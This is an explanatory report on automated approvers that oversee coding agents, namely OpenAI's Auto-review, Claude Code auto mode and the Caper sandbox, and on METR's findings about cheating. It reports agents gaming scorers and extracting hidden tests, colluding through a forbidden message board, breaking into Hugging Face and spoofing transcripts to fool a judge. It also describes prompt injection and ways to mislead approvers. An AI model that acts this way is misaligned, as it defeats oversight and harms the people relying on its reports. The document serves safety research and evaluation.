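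OpenAI measured safety on artificial cases because truly dangerous requests are rare in its traffic. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted, such as by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of prompt injection cases that involved running outside code, exposing secrets or uploading data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included attacks that delete or alter data, though OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't very serious.

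A third test used whole runs and counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have denied any of its actions. The reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. This standard is easier to meet because a long run gives the reviewer many chances to deny an action. A reviewer that denied 1% of actions at random would catch 63% of runs with 100 actions.

OpenAI reports that its human and automated red teams found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. It also says that Auto-review doesn't protect against an agent that strategically hides its intentions, because such an agent could make a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox. For example, an agent that falsified a test result in its own project folder might never trigger a review.

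According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature, the reviewer gets the agent's proposed action and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, "but it does so rarely". In practice it is therefore close to a transcript-only judge, and its test scores are weak evidence of how much the checks help.

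### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's auto mode approves or blocks actions by its coding agent, Claude Code. File reads and edits inside the project go ahead without review. A classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company hides the rest of the transcript.

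Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved something. It also removes tool results, because web pages and files are the main route for prompt injection. If a planted note tells the agent to send passwords to a website, the classifier sees only an attempt to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block it.

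The classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or tool results, so if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never gave that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Even so, Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. With the user's messages removed as well, the classifier caught the most dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

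The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier evaluates the same evidence again, this time with written reasoning.

| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked among 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed among 52 real actions that went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

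The 17% corresponds to about nine actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it excludes actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (the pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history, and inspecting the files wouldn't show whether they had. *Ajar* (2026), a study of defences for agents, also shows how much the user's words matter. When the user's message told the agent to make a call, auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried. They had to put the instruction in the system prompt, the developer's background instructions,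 to get a verdict on the call itself.

### Adding facts about the environment

Anthropic has since given the classifier some information about the environment. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes checks on whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code there. The classifier also sees a list of files with uncommitted changes before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. These facts come from the software around the agent, not from the agent's own account. An attacker may be able to choose a file's name and plant an instruction in it, but these facts leave much less room for one than a web page does.

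Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research tested auto mode with artificial attacks. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those that Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic mainly credits the extra context, but it also added rules about handling data, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the context.

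Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered at least 50 requests refused it only about 5% of the time. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, with nothing of their own at risk. Still, the study suggests that an AI approver can easily catch more dangerous commands than a person who is tired of answering requests.

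Comparing the two companies' approvers is harder. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Agent | Without an approver | With its company's approver |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Auto mode had much better results than Auto-review, but this is poor evidence that it is the better approver. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, so it had almost none left to stop, which is good evidence that the models themselves differed in this test. Auto-review prevented about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and OpenAI has updated it since.

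### Running a command before approving it

Neither company's approver normally finds out what a command does before deciding. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter with the command "make clean && make". The command is supposed to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the temporary files, while in another it removes the source code and its history. An approver that reads only the command cannot tell these cases apart.

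The Caper system saves a snapshot of the agent's environment, runs the command there and holds back the output. It then gives an AI approver a short report of what happened, including changed files, attempts to use the network and reads of files that contain passwords. If the approver allows the command, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked a command in one of the 102 harmless twins. An approver that used predicted effects instead of observed ones reduced harm but not wrongful blocking.

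This is some of the clearest evidence in favour of access, though it comes from a test the researchers designed around hidden effects. Caper's lead was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark with more varied dangers. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with the other systems. The comparison included auto mode, but with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's own classifier model, so it doesn't measure the product customers use.

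Suppose an agent wants to run a script that removes duplicate customers.

| Approver | What it would know about the script |
|---|---|
| Auto-review | Whatever the transcript shows, and the script's contents if it decides to look |
| Auto mode | The script's contents if the agent wrote it in this session, but probably not if it was already there |
| Caper | That the script changed the customer data, if the data is inside the snapshot, but which customers it removed only if they are listed in a small text file |

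If the database is on another server, Caper can't help much, because it blocks outside connections during the trial. It would detect the attempt to connect but nothing about the 412 rows.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators face a similar problem when they measure what a model can do, because a correct result doesn't prove that the model did the task. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating.

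| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

The model cheated on some tasks. In one case, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

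The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator leaves those three tasks out, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the 60% rate puts the 50% horizon above 20 hours.

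None of the rules gives an accurate measure of ability. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Leaving out tasks where the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest ones. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

The lowest estimate also depends on the evaluator finding the cheating, since it will record an honest success if a model hides a trick well enough. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which an ordinary customer's reviewer may not have. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, but warned that a later model with less visible misconduct might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

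### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, with help from Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

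In the ExploitGym benchmark, an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a secret text called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents given such programs began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages, though they should have been isolated from one another.

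Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted the calculated flags and passed, because OpenAI hadn't set up a model to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. But they believed it had, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal more about the scorer.

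The agents' belief that a judge would read the transcript also gave them a reason to falsify it. Some learned to replace the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of such changes in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All were small, obvious trials, and their setup steps were still visible. A judge that trusted the recorded tool results would still have been wrong about what those commands did. The investigators could also have missed more careful falsification.

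The investigators' conclusion about motive rests on unusually good evidence, including the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. But three people couldn't read all of that in six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it didn't make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of this model. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

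OpenAI also had warnings that it didn't act on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, more than a week before the attack began. Better detection doesn't help if nobody follows up on an alert. In its technical report, OpenAI says its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators didn't test this claim because their agreed scope didn't include judging the safeguards.

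The incident also doesn't show how often agents attack their evaluators. More than 90% of the agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but these agents had already found a forbidden channel and kept using it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of them. The agents were also taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and many impossible tasks, which is very different from tidying a customer database.

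METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. To calculate an incident rate, companies would also have to count the runs with no recorded incident and check enough of them to estimate how many incidents they had missed.
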